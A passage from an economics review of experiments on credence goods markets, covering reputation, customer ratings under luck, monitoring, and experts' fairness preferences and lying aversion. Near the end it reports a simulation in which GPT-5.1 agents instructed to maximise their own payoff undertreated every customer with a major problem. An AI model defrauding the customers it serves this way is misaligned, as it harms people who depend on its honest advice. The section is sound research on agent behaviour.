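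Public histories may also have intensified the competition. Between rounds 1 and 10, the high price fell further when customers could see everybody's history (p = 0.045). Mimra and colleagues suggest that seeing what others had paid made customers more sensitive to price.

### Was it the competition or the price level?

The fixed prices stopped experts from undercutting one another and also guaranteed a generous high price of 8. Experts might have behaved just as well in a competitive market if the price had stayed at 8.

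The check with prices of 3 and 7 was meant to separate these effects. It halved an honest expert's profit per customer from 2 points to 1. Undertreatment in these eight markets was about 31 percent, which was not significantly different from the markets with prices of 4 and 8 (p = 0.186) but significantly lower than under price competition (p = 0.011). The exact level of the fixed price therefore does not seem to explain the main result.

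However, a price of 7 is well above what most customers paid in the competitive markets. The table below shows why this matters for an expert who always cures the problem and always charges the high price. Undertreating a customer instead would save the expert 4 points, but the customer would never return. The last two columns show how many further visits the expert would have to lose before honesty was the better choice.

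| High price | Average profit per visit | Visits needed if this is the only customer | Visits needed if the expert has other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | Honesty never pays | 4 |

Lowering the price from 8 to 7 makes little difference to this calculation. Lowering it from 7 to 5 matters much more, at least for an expert with one customer, but the check did not cover prices in that range. It shows that reputation can work with a smaller markup, but not that it would work at the prices competition produced.

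There is some evidence that low prices are not the whole explanation. In the first round, competing experts posted an average high price of 7.39, more than the 7 points in the check. Across all the main markets, undertreatment rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a round, so it was probably already common in the competitive markets while posted prices were still high. (Customers may have picked the cheaper experts, so the prices they accepted could have been lower.) An expert deciding whether to be honest also has to consider future prices. In the fixed-price markets, everyone knew the price would stay high until round 9, whereas competing experts had good reason to expect rivals to undercut them.

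An experimenter could separate the effect of low prices from the effect of letting experts undercut their rivals by taking the prices from each competitive market and imposing them, round by round, on a market where experts cannot change them. If undertreatment stayed near 60 percent, low prices would be the cause, and if it fell to 30 percent, the cause would be the freedom to undercut.

The design also lacks a fixed-price market with anonymous experts. Without one, it is hard to be sure that fixed prices made reputation more effective, because they might have made experts more honest even if nobody could recognise them. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Dulleck, Johnston and colleagues. Mimra and colleagues report that its anonymous markets were less efficient with fixed prices than when experts chose their own. That result and the jump in undertreatment in round 9 both suggest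 that fixed prices help only when experts have a reputation to protect. But customers in those anonymous markets could not choose their expert, so the two experiments differ in more than reputation.

The results concern price competition and do not imply that customers are worse off with more experts to choose from. Every market in Cologne had four experts, and customers could always switch. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, found that German garages facing more intense competition overcharged less often, while garages in financial difficulty overcharged more. The second finding is easier to reconcile with the laboratory results, since the prices of a garage that is short of money may leave it little profit to protect.

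## How customers rate experts when outcomes depend on luck

In the standard game, a customer whose problem remains after treatment knows that the expert undertreated them. A real patient who doesn't get better can't be sure of this, because the right medicine sometimes fails and a careful doctor sometimes misreads a test. People who look for an expert online also mostly see other customers' opinions, not full records like those in the Cologne experiment. If those opinions depend on luck, customers may avoid honest experts and return to dishonest ones.

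### Ratings when failure proves undertreatment

Ratings can work well when customers have clear evidence to base them on. Angerer and colleagues found that five-star ratings significantly improved their experimental market and were a good substitute for private histories in efficiency and customers' earnings. Combining the two brought no further gain, mainly because the market was already very efficient with either one.

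Angerer and colleagues first ran the experiment with medical wording, then planned a second version with neutral wording, which they registered in 2023. The market in that version is much like the standard game, in which customers choose their expert and the major treatment has a price of 8. After each visit, customers can give the expert one to five stars. From round 5 onwards, everyone sees each expert's average rating, including the experts when they choose a treatment and a price. The researchers planned to recruit 192 students in Innsbruck, with six matching groups in each of four conditions.

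Private histories alone made this market efficient, although they had achieved little in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. A likely reason is that experts in the earlier experiment set their own prices, which Mimra and colleagues found to increase undertreatment. As in the standard game, customers could recognise undertreatment but not overcharging, so they could give five stars to an expert who had just overcharged them.

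### Advice that can be wrong and services that can fail

Schniter and colleagues added luck in an online experiment with 297 experts and 324 customers, recruited in the United States in early 2021. In each of three rounds, the computer gives the customer a minor or a major problem with equal probability. An expert tests the customer and recommends either the expert's own service, which suits a major problem, or a cheap do-it-yourself repair, which suits a minor one. The customer can ignore this advice. The expert earns 1 point for the consultation, and 3 points in total if the customer buys the service. The only profitable way to cheat is therefore to recommend the service to a customer with a minor problem, which leads to overtreatment.

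Each expert decided once what to recommend for each possible test result, and the computer applied those decisions in all three rounds. The measured rate of dishonesty therefore cannot depend on which experts customers avoided, and each expert counts as an independent observation. In half of the conditions, customers rated the advice as "satisfied", "neutral" or "unsatisfied", and the next customer saw the expert's most recent rating. From the second round, customers could skip the consultation.

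In the version without uncertainty, a customer who buys the service earns 27 points with a major problem and 11 with a minor one. Do-it-yourself repair earns 19 points with either problem, or 20 if the customer skips the consultation. A customer who earns 11 points therefore knows the advice was dishonest. In the standard game, customers never find out about overtreatment, so this version is closer to an experience good, which makes it easier for ratings to work.

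The other two versions add uncertainty. In one, the test is right only 75 percent of the time, so a customer who earns 11 points may be the victim of an honest mistake. In the other, the test is always right, but the service and the do-it-yourself repair each work only 67 percent of the time. A customer who buys a service that fails earns 1 point, whatever the problem was. If the service works, the customer earns 40 points with a major problem and 16 with a minor one, so a customer who earns 16 points knows the advice was dishonest.

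In the table, the figure before each arrow is for markets without ratings and the figure after it for markets with them.

| Version | Dishonest experts | Customers who followed first-round advice to buy | Extra points a round from lying | Customer's points a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 19.6% → 6.0% | 87% → 77% | 0.21 → 0.62 | 21.7 → 21.1 |
| Test right 75% of the time | 12.0% → 7.8% | 82% → 77% | 0.35 → −0.08 | 19.3 → 20.4 |
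| Service works 67% of the time | 14.0% → 8.0% | 96% → 82% | 0.57 → 0.34 | 21.2 → 20.1 |

Dishonesty was lower with ratings in all three versions, but none of the differences is significant on its own. Pooling them gives a p-value of 0.045. The published percentages imply that 22 of 146 experts were dishonest without ratings and 11 of 151 with them. One more dishonest expert with ratings would have pushed the p-value above 0.05, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

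Uncertainty did not make experts more dishonest, although Schniter and colleagues had predicted that it would by giving them an excuse. The paper exists only as a working paper marked as a preliminary draft, and its abstracts differ on this result. In one version, uncertainty reduces dishonesty, and in another it has no effect. The second is the better summary, because the lower rates of 12 and 14 percent without ratings are not significantly different from 19.6 percent (p = 0.44 and 0.63).

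Customers in the markets with ratings followed first-round advice less often, although no ratings existed yet and they knew they would be able to punish bad advice. The draft gives a p-value of 0.003 for this difference, but that doesn't match its own percentages. Those percentages imply that customers followed 80 of 91 recommendations in markets without ratings and 68 of 86 in markets with them. The p-value would then be about 0.11, so the difference may be due to chance.

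The figures for what experts gained by lying are also unreliable. If every customer consulted and followed the advice, an expert who always recommended the service would earn 3 points a round, 1 more than an honest expert. The actual gains were smaller and varied without a clear pattern. The gain seems to have been largest in the version with ratings and no uncertainty, where it should have been smallest, but only three experts lied there.

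Ratings reduced experts' earnings from about 1.7 to 1.5 points a round (p = 0.005), while customers' earnings did not change significantly. If ratings had only stopped dishonest sales, customers would have gained 8 points for every 2 that experts lost. Some of the lost business must therefore have come from customers who refused good advice or avoided honest experts.

### Blaming the unlucky and excusing the dishonest

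The ratings help explain this. The next table covers customers who followed the expert's advice and were disappointed or had reason to be.

| Version | What happened | Points | Unsatisfied | Neutral | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | Bought the service for a minor problem | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Test right 75% of the time | Bought the service for a minor problem | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
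| Service works 67% of the time | Bought the service, which failed | 1 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Service works 67% of the time | Bought the service for a minor problem, and it worked | 16 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Service works 67% of the time | Repaired it themselves, and the repair failed | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Without uncertainty, customers' ratings mostly reflected whether the expert had been honest. Four of the five customers who received provably dishonest advice said they were unsatisfied, while those who received honest advice almost never did.

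When services could fail, 19 of the 22 customers whose purchase failed gave the expert the worst rating, even though chance alone caused the failures. At the rate of dishonesty in that market, only about two of the 22 would have received dishonest advice. Only three customers in that market had proof of dishonest advice, and none of them gave a bad rating, though three people are too few to establish a pattern.

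Schniter and colleagues compare the first error to "shooting the messenger", referring to experiments in which people came to dislike whoever told them bad news. Customers were much more forgiving when a do-it-yourself repair failed, perhaps because the expert had earned nothing from it, or because they saw the repair as their own choice. A simpler explanation is that customers rated experts mostly by how much they themselves had earned. A failed purchase left a customer with 1 point, the worst result in the game, while a customer who bought a service that was unnecessary but worked still had 16.

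Leniency is easier to defend when the expert's test is unreliable. Six of the 14 customers who bought the service for a minor problem said they were satisfied, which Schniter and colleagues describe as giving experts the benefit of the doubt. Honest mistakes were common. With a test that is wrong a quarter of the time and 7.8 percent of experts dishonest, about three in four of these customers would have had an honest expert. They were right to treat the expert as probably honest, though a rating of "neutral" would have been more informative to the next customer than "satisfied". Research on online marketplaces suggests that people are also lenient because they feel bad about leaving negative feedback.

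### How much a bad rating should lower trust

Bayes' rule shows how much these errors matter to the next customer. Suppose that one expert in ten is dishonest, close to the average in the experiment, and that customers follow the advice they get. Let *D* be the chance that a dishonest expert gets an "unsatisfied" rating from a visit, and *H* the chance that an honest one does. After an "unsatisfied" rating, the chance that the expert is dishonest is

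0.1 × *D* / (0.1 × *D* + 0.9 × *H*).

Without uncertainty, half of a dishonest expert's customers have a minor problem and earn 11 points, and 80 percent of that half give a bad rating. The other half earn 27 points, and 2 percent of them give a bad rating. Overall, 41 percent of a dishonest expert's customers therefore give a bad rating (*D*). The same calculation for an honest expert gives 1 percent (*H*). A bad rating should raise the probability that an expert is dishonest from 10 to 82 percent.

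The next table applies the same calculation to all three versions. The last column shows what a bad rating would mean if customers gave one only when their earnings suggested dishonest advice (11 points in the first two versions, 16 in the third).

| Version | Bad rating for an honest expert | Bad rating for a dishonest expert | Chance of dishonesty after a bad rating | The same, if customers rated only on evidence |
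|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 1% | 41% | 82% | 100% |
| Test right 75% of the time | 6% | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| Service works 67% of the time | 23% | 29% | 12% | 100% |

The two kinds of luck weaken ratings for different reasons. When the test is unreliable, even careful customers could not produce informative ratings, because dishonest advice and an honest mistake look the same to them. When the service is unreliable, a dishonest expert gives himself away on one visit in three, and a bad rating could be conclusive. Customers' habit of blaming experts for failures makes it almost worthless. (These figures rest on small numbers, especially the five customers with proof of dishonesty in the first version and the three in the last.)

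After a bad rating, a sensible customer would stay away in the version without uncertainty but consult the expert in the other two. Without uncertainty, consulting an honest expert is worth 23 points on average, consulting a dishonest one 19, and staying away 20. The customer should therefore stay away only if the chance of dishonesty is above 75 percent, which it is after a bad rating. The threshold is the same when the service is unreliable, but the chance of dishonesty after a bad rating is only 12 percent, so a customer who stays away gives up about 2.5 points. When the test is unreliable, honest advice is worth only 21 points and the threshold is 50 percent. The chance of dishonesty is still below that, so the customer should go, though the gain is small.

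Across the three versions, actual customers were 61 percentage points more likely to consult an expert rated "satisfied" than one rated "unsatisfied." Schniter and colleagues found no sign that customers reacted less to ratings when the ratings were less reliable. They note that Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also found that people may rely too heavily on ratings when deciding whether to trust an expert.

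Uninformative ratings also weaken experts' incentive to be honest. Suppose that a single bad rating ends an expert's business, and that customers otherwise always consult and follow the advice. An honest expert then earns an average of 2 points a round and a dishonest one 3, for as long as each still has customers. Over three rounds, this comes to:

| Version | Ratings based only on evidence: honest | Dishonest | Ratings customers actually gave: honest | Dishonest |
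|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Test right 75% of the time | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Service works 67% of the time | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

Given the ratings customers actually gave, experts earn only slightly more by being honest than by lying when there is no uncertainty, and they earn much more by lying in the other two versions. A selfish expert who understood this would lie far more often when luck plays a part. Yet with ratings, only 6 to 8 percent of experts lied in each version, so most of them must have been honest for some reason other than careful calculation.

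### When fear of complaints leads to overtreatment

An expert who knows that customers will blame him for bad luck can protect himself by choosing a treatment that never fails. Doctors call this defensive medicine, and it harms patients if the safer treatment costs more than the extra safety is worth to them. *Sellers’ Defensive Behavior in Credence Goods Markets with Uncertain Outcomes* (Song, 2022) studied whether a public record can prevent this behavior.

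In Song's game, one customer in five has a major problem. The appropriate treatment works 87.5 percent of the time. A minor treatment fixes a major problem only 12.5 percent of the time, while a major treatment always fixes a minor problem. Customers can see which treatment they received, but if a minor treatment fails, they cannot tell whether they were undertreated or unlucky. They can then demand compensation, which costs them 20 points and forces the expert to pay them 160. Song calls this "crying" and intends it to represent lawsuits, hostile reviews and confrontations with doctors, though the instructions to participants used neutral words.

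A cure is worth 120 points. The major treatment is priced at 80 and costs the expert 40, while the minor treatment is priced at 50 and costs the expert nothing. For a customer with a minor problem, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Treatment | Customer's response to failure | Expert's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Accepts it | 50 | 55 |
| Minor | Demands compensation | 30 | 72.5 |
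| Major | Cannot demand compensation | 40 | 40 |

Both sides would be better off agreeing on the minor treatment without complaints than on the major treatment. But when a treatment fails, the customer gains 140 points by complaining. An expert who expects this gives everyone the major treatment, so a customer with a minor problem gets 40 points instead of 55. Simply banning complaints would not help, because an expert would then earn 10 points more by undertreating customers with major problems.

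In theory, reputation can keep experts honest even when outcomes depend on luck. Song let each customer see the expert's whole record of treatments, results and complaints, and told everyone whether any customer had complained in each earlier round. In one equilibrium, experts begin with appropriate treatment and customers accept failures. After a minor treatment fails, that expert's next two customers threaten to complain, so he gives them the major treatment, and then customers trust him again. The expert loses about 13 points while he is distrusted. Undertreatment fails seven times in eight, so the expected loss from it is about 12 points, slightly more than the 10 points it saves. If any customer ever complains, customers switch permanently to complaining and experts to overtreating.

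Even in this equilibrium, customers punish honest experts for bad luck. Appropriate minor treatments fail in one round out of ten, and each failure leads to two rounds of overtreatment, so the market works as it should only five-sixths of the time. Customers know these failures are accidental but have to punish them anyway, because otherwise experts would start to undertreat.

Song tested this with 160 participants, mostly students at the University of Michigan, who played at least 60 rounds in groups of four experts and four customers. Five groups played in each of four conditions, with and without the public record and with and without a "nudge". The nudge was an extra question before the game, in which participants calculated what both sides would earn if experts treated customers appropriately and customers didn't complain, and what they would earn if experts overtreated and customers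 complained.

Without the record or the nudge, most experts overtreated and most customers complained. The record alone significantly reduced complaints, but the complaint rate stayed above 70 percent, so the major treatment still paid experts more. The minor treatment earned them 50 points minus 20 times the chance of a complaint, so it paid more than the major treatment only if fewer than half of customers would complain.

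Experts overtreated significantly less and gave appropriate treatment more often only in the condition with both the record and the nudge, and only late in the game. Song reports a weak improvement in efficiency. Complaints did not fall significantly in this condition, so some experts were probably giving up money by treating customers properly. It is also hard to say how much the record contributed, since the nudge was a message to both sides that they could do better together.

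Experts may also avoid help with a difficult diagnosis to protect their reputation. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) reports two online experiments in which experts differed in ability and could pay for an algorithm that helped them decide. High-ability experts were significantly less likely than low-ability ones to buy it when they could build a reputation, but there was no difference when they could not. If customers see the purchase as a sign of low ability, a good expert has a reason to avoid the algorithm even when it would improve the advice.

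### When ratings reflect something other than honesty

An average rating can also mislead because customers want different things. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran an online experiment on ordinary products, with no expert involved. Ratings raised earnings when all customers ranked the products the same way. When tastes differed, ratings did not change average earnings but shifted money towards the type of customer that early ratings happened to favour.

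Differences in need could cause a similar problem for experts. A doctor who gives everybody the minor treatment will please patients with minor problems and fail the rest, so his average rating depends partly on who came to see him. Bohren and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to filter ratings by type of customer. Patients would find such a filter hard to use, because they don't know how serious their problem is until they have seen the doctor.

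Ratings can lose their value just because people doubt them. In a laboratory experiment prompted by the spread of fake reviews, Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues found that a lack of confidence in reviews reduced trade, quality and total gains, whether people distrusted the positive reviews, the negative ones or both. Markets can therefore suffer when everybody ignores ratings, as well as when people rely on them too much.

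The most encouraging evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Disclosing Physician Ratings* (Eyring, 2020) studied an American health care system that began publishing patients' ratings of its doctors. The doctors' ratings improved, and so did objective measures of quality that the system did not publish. Eyring attributes this to doctors spending more time with patients, which patients liked and which also improved their care. Ratings can therefore be useful even when patients cannot judge the treatment, as long as what pleases patients also benefits them. Spending more time with patients probably does both, but an unnecessary antibiotic or scan may please a patient without helping.

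### Checking the treatment instead of its result

A more direct remedy is to have someone competent check the expert's work. *Monitoring institutions in health care markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel, 2020) tested this in a medical version of the standard game. Prices were fixed at 3 and 8, and a patient who stayed away lost 4 points, to represent an untreated illness. In some markets, patients could pay for a check on their own treatment. In others, a third party checked at random, and everyone knew the probability of a check, which was 10, 35 or 65 percent. A doctor exposed by a check had to pay a fine.

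Checks at patients' request significantly reduced both undertreatment and overcharging, as did random checks at rates of 35 and 65 percent. Efficiency also rose in these markets, even after subtracting the cost of monitoring. Random checks at a rate of 10 percent had no significant effect. The other results held when checks cost more and when they did not always reveal the truth.

Monitoring's clearest advantage over ratings is its effect on overcharging, because an inspector who can see the diagnosis can recognise a false bill. Monitoring also does not depend on whether the treatment worked, so a competent inspector would not penalise an honest expert who was unlucky.

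Checks can be less frequent when the fine is larger. At prices of 3 and 8, overcharging earns a doctor 5 extra points. A doctor who cares only about money, and ignores any effect on later business, will stop overcharging if the probability of a check times the fine is more than 5 points. The fine must be above 50 points if the probability is 10 percent, but only above about 14 points if it is 35 percent. The German body that reviews hospital bills checks roughly 5 to 15 percent of inpatient cases, around the level that made no difference in the laboratory. But low rates can work with harsher penalties. Angerer and colleagues cite another experiment in which participants acting as doctors falsely reported newborns' weights for higher pay. Those caught in an audit lost everything except their fee for turning up, and a 10 percent chance of an audit cut false reports from almost three-quarters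 to about half.

Checks at the patient's request may be the best complement to ratings, because they don't require an inspector to look at every case, and the threat alone restrained doctors even when a check was expensive. They could be most useful where treatments sometimes fail by chance, because a disappointed patient could find out whether the doctor was at fault before leaving a bad rating. In the main conditions of this experiment, however, the major treatment always cured the patient, so a patient who was still ill already knew that the doctor was at fault.

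## Whether honesty comes from reputation or from the expert's own preferences

At least 80 percent of experts in the online experiment by Schniter and colleagues gave honest advice even when nobody rated them. In the unregulated anonymous market that Dulleck and colleagues studied, 27 percent of experts treated every customer appropriately. Reputation cannot make these experts more honest, and others may cheat no matter what they stand to lose. If most experts belong to one of these two groups, the measured effect of reputation will be small even if it makes everyone else much more honest.

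### How the mix of experts changes the result

Suppose some experts always cure major problems and some never do. The rest undertreat half the time when they are anonymous, but only a quarter of the time when customers can recognise them. The table shows what an experimenter would measure in three samples.

| Always honest | Respond to reputation | Always undertreat | Undertreatment without reputation | Undertreatment with reputation | Fall |
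|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 points |
| 27% | 44% | 29% | 51% | 40% | 11 points |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The overall fraud rate at the start is almost the same in all three samples, so the experimenter can't infer anything about the mix of experts from it. Yet the measured effect is eight times as large in the last sample as in the first.

The middle row uses the shares that Dulleck and colleagues reported for their unregulated anonymous market. The remaining 44 percent of experts must have undertreated a little over half the time to produce the overall undertreatment rate of 53 percent, so the assumption of one half is realistic. An experiment of that size could detect changes of somewhat more than 20 points, so it would probably have missed the 11-point fall, even though reputation halved undertreatment among the experts who responded.

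This calculation may be too pessimistic about the consistent cheats. An expert who always cheats when anonymous may simply be selfish, and in the reputation equilibrium selfish experts behave better to keep their customers. If reputation also reformed half of the consistent cheats, the fall in the middle row would be about 25 points. We can therefore use an anonymous market to count the experts who are already honest, whom reputation cannot improve, but not those who would keep cheating even with a reputation to protect.

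The shares are also uncertain because each expert's record was short. With trade at 45 percent, an expert served about seven customers in 16 rounds, of whom three or four had major problems. An expert who chose each treatment by coin toss would still have had about a 15 percent chance of never undertreating anyone. Some of the experts who seemed incorruptible were probably inconsistent and avoided undertreating anyone by chance.

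### A test of what experts care about

Removing experts' financial interest in the choice of treatment is a more direct way to learn about their motives. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, do this with prices of 4 and 8 in a market with verifiability. Both markups are 2 points, so the expert earns the same from either treatment, and the choice affects only what the customer gets.

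| Problem | Treatment | Expert's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor | 2 | 6 |
| Minor | Major | 2 | 2 |
| Major | Major | 2 | 2 |
| Major | Minor | 2 | −4 |

An expert who wants the total gains to be as large as possible gives the appropriate treatment in both cases. An expert who dislikes inequality gives everybody the major treatment, because it leaves both sides with 2 points. A spiteful expert always gives the wrong treatment, and an expert who likes inequality always gives the minor treatment. A purely selfish expert might do any of these things.

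To test whether experts would also give up earnings to act on their preferences, Kerschbamer and colleagues varied the low price between 3 and 7 while keeping the high price at 8. At prices of 5 and 8, for example, the expert earns 3 points from the minor treatment and 2 from the major one, so curing a major problem means giving up a point. The experiment had 128 participants in 16 matching groups. The computer set the prices and rematched participants anonymously after each round, so no expert could build a reputation.

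Of the 64 experts, Kerschbamer and colleagues could classify 53, using their choices in the last 12 rounds.

| Behaviour | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up money in line with a taste for larger total gains | 13 | 25% |
| Gave up money in line with a dislike of inequality | 10 | 19% |
| Followed their own payoff, but treated customers appropriately when it cost nothing | 13 | 25% |
| Followed their own payoff and did not reliably treat customers appropriately when it cost nothing | 17 | 32% |

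Economists usually assume that every expert maximizes their own payoff and does the right thing when their options pay the same. Only a quarter of the 53 experts fit that description. Three were willing to hurt a customer when it cost them nothing, but none would pay to do so.

Experts who acted on principle earned only a little less than the others. Those who preferred larger total gains earned an average of 2.37 points a visit and those who disliked inequality earned 2.22, compared with 2.48 for everyone else. But the classification is rough, because an expert served only about seven customers in the last 12 rounds, at four or five different pairs of prices. Many experts were therefore classified by just one or two decisions at prices of 4 and 8.

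### Why a sense of fairness can lead to overtreatment

At prices of 4 and 8, honest treatment of a minor problem gives the customer 6 points and the expert 2. An expert who resents this inequality can remove it by giving the major treatment instead. The expert still earns 2 points, but the customer's payoff falls to 2, so 4 points are wasted.

The next table shows how often this happened in rounds 7 to 16. Where it gives two figures, the second is for the half of the matching groups that never saw the prices 3 and 8.

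| Low price | Expert's extra profit from giving the minor treatment | Undertreatment | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 | 0 | 10%, 24% | 33%, 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 74%, 78% | 0%, 10% |
| 6 | 2 | 88%, 77% | 8%, 0% |
| 7 | 3 | 82%, 64% | 0%, 0% |

Each figure represents only about 20 customers, but overtreatment was clearly common at prices of 4 and 8, where it cost the expert nothing, and rare once it cost a point or more. Dulleck and colleagues had found a similar pattern when experts chose their own prices in the anonymous market with verifiability. Overtreatment there was 38 percent at prices of 4 and 8, and zero at 7 and 8.

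Dislike of inequality also helps explain why experts under verifiability preferred prices of 6 and 8, which gave an equal split, to the equal markups that theory predicts. Fewer than 5 percent of trades used equal markups. Kerschbamer and colleagues argue that equal markups are a fragile remedy because an expert earns the same whether he helps or hurts the customer. In a market with neither rule, theory predicts the worst possible treatment, so experts' other-regarding preferences can only improve the outcome.

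The Cologne experiment by Mimra and colleagues also fixed prices at 4 and 8, but customers could not verify which treatment they had received. An honest bill for a minor problem again left the expert with 2 points and the customer with 6, while overcharging gave the expert 6 and the customer 2. Some experts may therefore have overcharged because they thought the low price unfair, rather than out of greed.

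### How much a reputation must be worth

The undertreatment figures suggest that many experts could respond to reputation. Experts undertreated between 10 and 24 percent of customers with major problems when the minor treatment earned no extra profit, and about three-quarters when it earned one extra point. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most experts have fixed habits of honesty or fraud.

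Undertreatment was about as common in this experiment when it paid 1 extra point as when it paid 2 or 3, which suggests that a weak reputational incentive will achieve very little. Suppose that cheating a customer saves an expert 4 points and puts 2 points of later business at risk. The expert still gains 2 points, and most experts in the experiment cheated for that much. If the later business were worth 4 points, the net gain would be zero, and most of them would probably treat the customer properly. The effect of reputation would therefore appear quite suddenly, once the business at risk was worth about as much as the saving.

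In the unregulated market with assigned partners, a trusting customer's future business was worth just over 4 points to a selfish expert after round 2 and less than 4 after later rounds. Private histories may therefore have failed there because they put too little money at risk, even though many experts would have responded to a larger amount. The comparison is not exact, since experts have to work out the value of future business, whereas the experts in Kerschbamer and colleagues' experiment could read the gain from undertreatment directly from the prices.

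When a reputation is worth less than the saving, experts' own motives matter more. Grosskopf and Sarin found that these motives prevailed when they conflicted with reputation. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest selecting experts partly for their attitude to customers, for instance by looking for a record of volunteer work when admitting people to medical jobs. Selfish applicants would presumably start volunteering if it helped them get admitted, but Kerschbamer and colleagues expect volunteering to take more effort for them than for people who enjoy helping.

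### The cost of telling a lie

An expert may care little about the customer's payoff and still dislike lying. Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026), in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, model this dislike as a personal cost, *k*, which differs between experts. An expert who diagnoses a minor problem can claim it is severe and ask for a price that is higher by *g*. The expert lies when *k* is less than *g*.

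Their model leaves out reputation, but it is easy to add. If lying also costs the expert an average of *f* in future business, the expert lies only when *k* is less than *g* − *f*. Reputation therefore changes the behaviour only of experts whose *k* is between *g* − *f* and *g*. Experts with a stronger aversion to lying were already honest, and those with a weaker one still lie. These are the same three types as before, but the middle group now grows as reputation becomes more valuable.

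Vranceanu and colleagues tested their model on 220 students at a French business school. In each of 24 rounds, each expert met a new customer, diagnosed the problem, recommended a basic or an expensive treatment and named a price, which the customer could accept or refuse. A cure was worth 100 points. The expensive treatment cost the expert 40 points, and the basic one cost nothing. A heavy fine deterred undertreatment, and customers never learned which treatment they had received. At the end, the computer picked one round for payment, at 10 euros per 100 points.

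About 75 percent of experts exaggerated minor problems at least half of the time, 18 percent did so less often, and about 6 percent never did. (The article's introduction gives the share who never lie as 5.45 percent, but in the results that figure is the share who repeatedly gave the expensive treatment for minor problems.) Experts asked for an average of 43 points when they admitted that a problem was minor and 64 when they lied about it. Customers accepted nearly four-fifths of each kind of offer, so lying was profitable.

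In a few cases, experts lied about the problem but then gave the expensive treatment they charged for. This earned them about 24 points after costs, much less than an honest recommendation would have. Vranceanu and colleagues suggest that these experts felt better about lying if they at least did the work. The experts may also have been confused, since the behaviour became rarer as the game went on.

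Individual experts were fairly consistent in how much they lied. In a statistical model of lying, lasting differences between people account for about 60 percent of the variation that the measured factors do not explain, and for about 80 percent in the last 12 rounds. But neither donations to charity nor choices in a separate task about inequality predicted who would lie, so choosing generous people might not help an employer find honest experts.

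The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many experts were close to changing their minds about whether to lie. In some sessions the diagnosis was always right, and in others experts mistook 20 percent of minor problems for severe ones. The average gain from lying was 19 points in the first case and 25 in the second, but experts lied about equally often, 68 and 69 percent of the time on average. With only about 36 experts in each condition, a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result fits Kerschbamer and colleagues' experiment, in which fraud barely increased once it was already profitable.

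The experts studied by Schniter and colleagues were mostly honest, and far more so than the students at the French business school. One likely reason is that lying did more harm in their experiment. A lie earned the expert 2 points and reduced the customer's payoff by 8, whereas at the business school it mostly moved money from one person to the other. The samples also differed, and Vranceanu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which business students told selfish lies more often than medical students. If 80 percent of experts are honest without reputation, reputation can reduce dishonesty by at most 20 percentage points. It could have had a much larger effect among the business students.

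### Letting customers see an expert's motives

If experts differ so much, customers would benefit from knowing what a particular expert cares about. Erlei (2025) tested this in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, using single-round markets so that experts could not build a reputation. Human experts could let a large language model choose their prices and treatments, and in some conditions they could also choose its goal. The two most popular goals were maximizing the total payoff and maximizing the expert's own profit.

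When customers could see the chosen goal, they favoured experts who had committed to maximising the total payoff, and the market became very efficient even without liability or verifiability. The gain disappeared when customers could not see the goal. Seeing the goal helped customers decide whom to trust, as reputation is supposed to do. This worked because the software was bound by the goal, whereas a human expert can break a promise.

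### Preferences assigned by instruction

In their simulation with GPT-5.1 agents, Erlei and Meub assigned the experts a motive and varied whether customers could recognise them. They ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each condition. The table covers the markets with neither liability nor verifiability. The figure before each arrow is for anonymous experts, and the figure after it is for recognisable ones.

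| Goal given to the expert agents | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Total income per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 87% | 0% → 0% | 14.6 → 20.2 |
| Maximise own payoff | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 15.2 → 9.75 |
| Care only about fairness | 2% → 5% | 26% → 25% | 22.2 → 21.4 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 6% → 3% | 9% → 32% | 21.7 → 21.4 |

Telling expert agents to care about fairness or the joint payoff almost eliminated undertreatment, while reputation reduced it by at most 13 points. The agents told to care about fairness also overtreated about a quarter of customers with minor problems, roughly as Kerschbamer and colleagues would expect.

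Differences in customers' problems probably explain most of the large changes in income that reputation seemed to cause when experts had no stated goal or were told to maximise their own payoff. An expert who gives everybody the minor treatment cures only customers with minor problems, who should make up half of the total. The self-interested experts undertreated every major problem, both when they were anonymous and when they were recognisable, but the published prices and profits imply that they cured 69 percent of their customers in the first case and 48 percent in the second. The anonymous experts' customers must therefore have had far fewer major problems.

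With equal numbers of minor and major problems and the same amount of trade, income per round would have been about 10.1 points without reputation and 10.8 with it, so the apparent harm disappears. For experts with no stated goal, the same correction leaves a smaller increase, from about 10.7 to 12.7 points. Chance is unlikely to have produced such an uneven mix of minor and major problems over several hundred visits, unless the 15 markets in a condition shared much of the same sequence of problems.

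The effect of the stated goals on fraud is too large for this to explain, but it is unsurprising. An agent told to care only about fairness, or only about the joint payoff, has little reason to undertreat customers. The simulation therefore does not show how common such motives are among people. It was also a poor test of reputation, since the customer agents looked mainly at prices and did little to punish fraud. None of these figures are human data, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with newer models.

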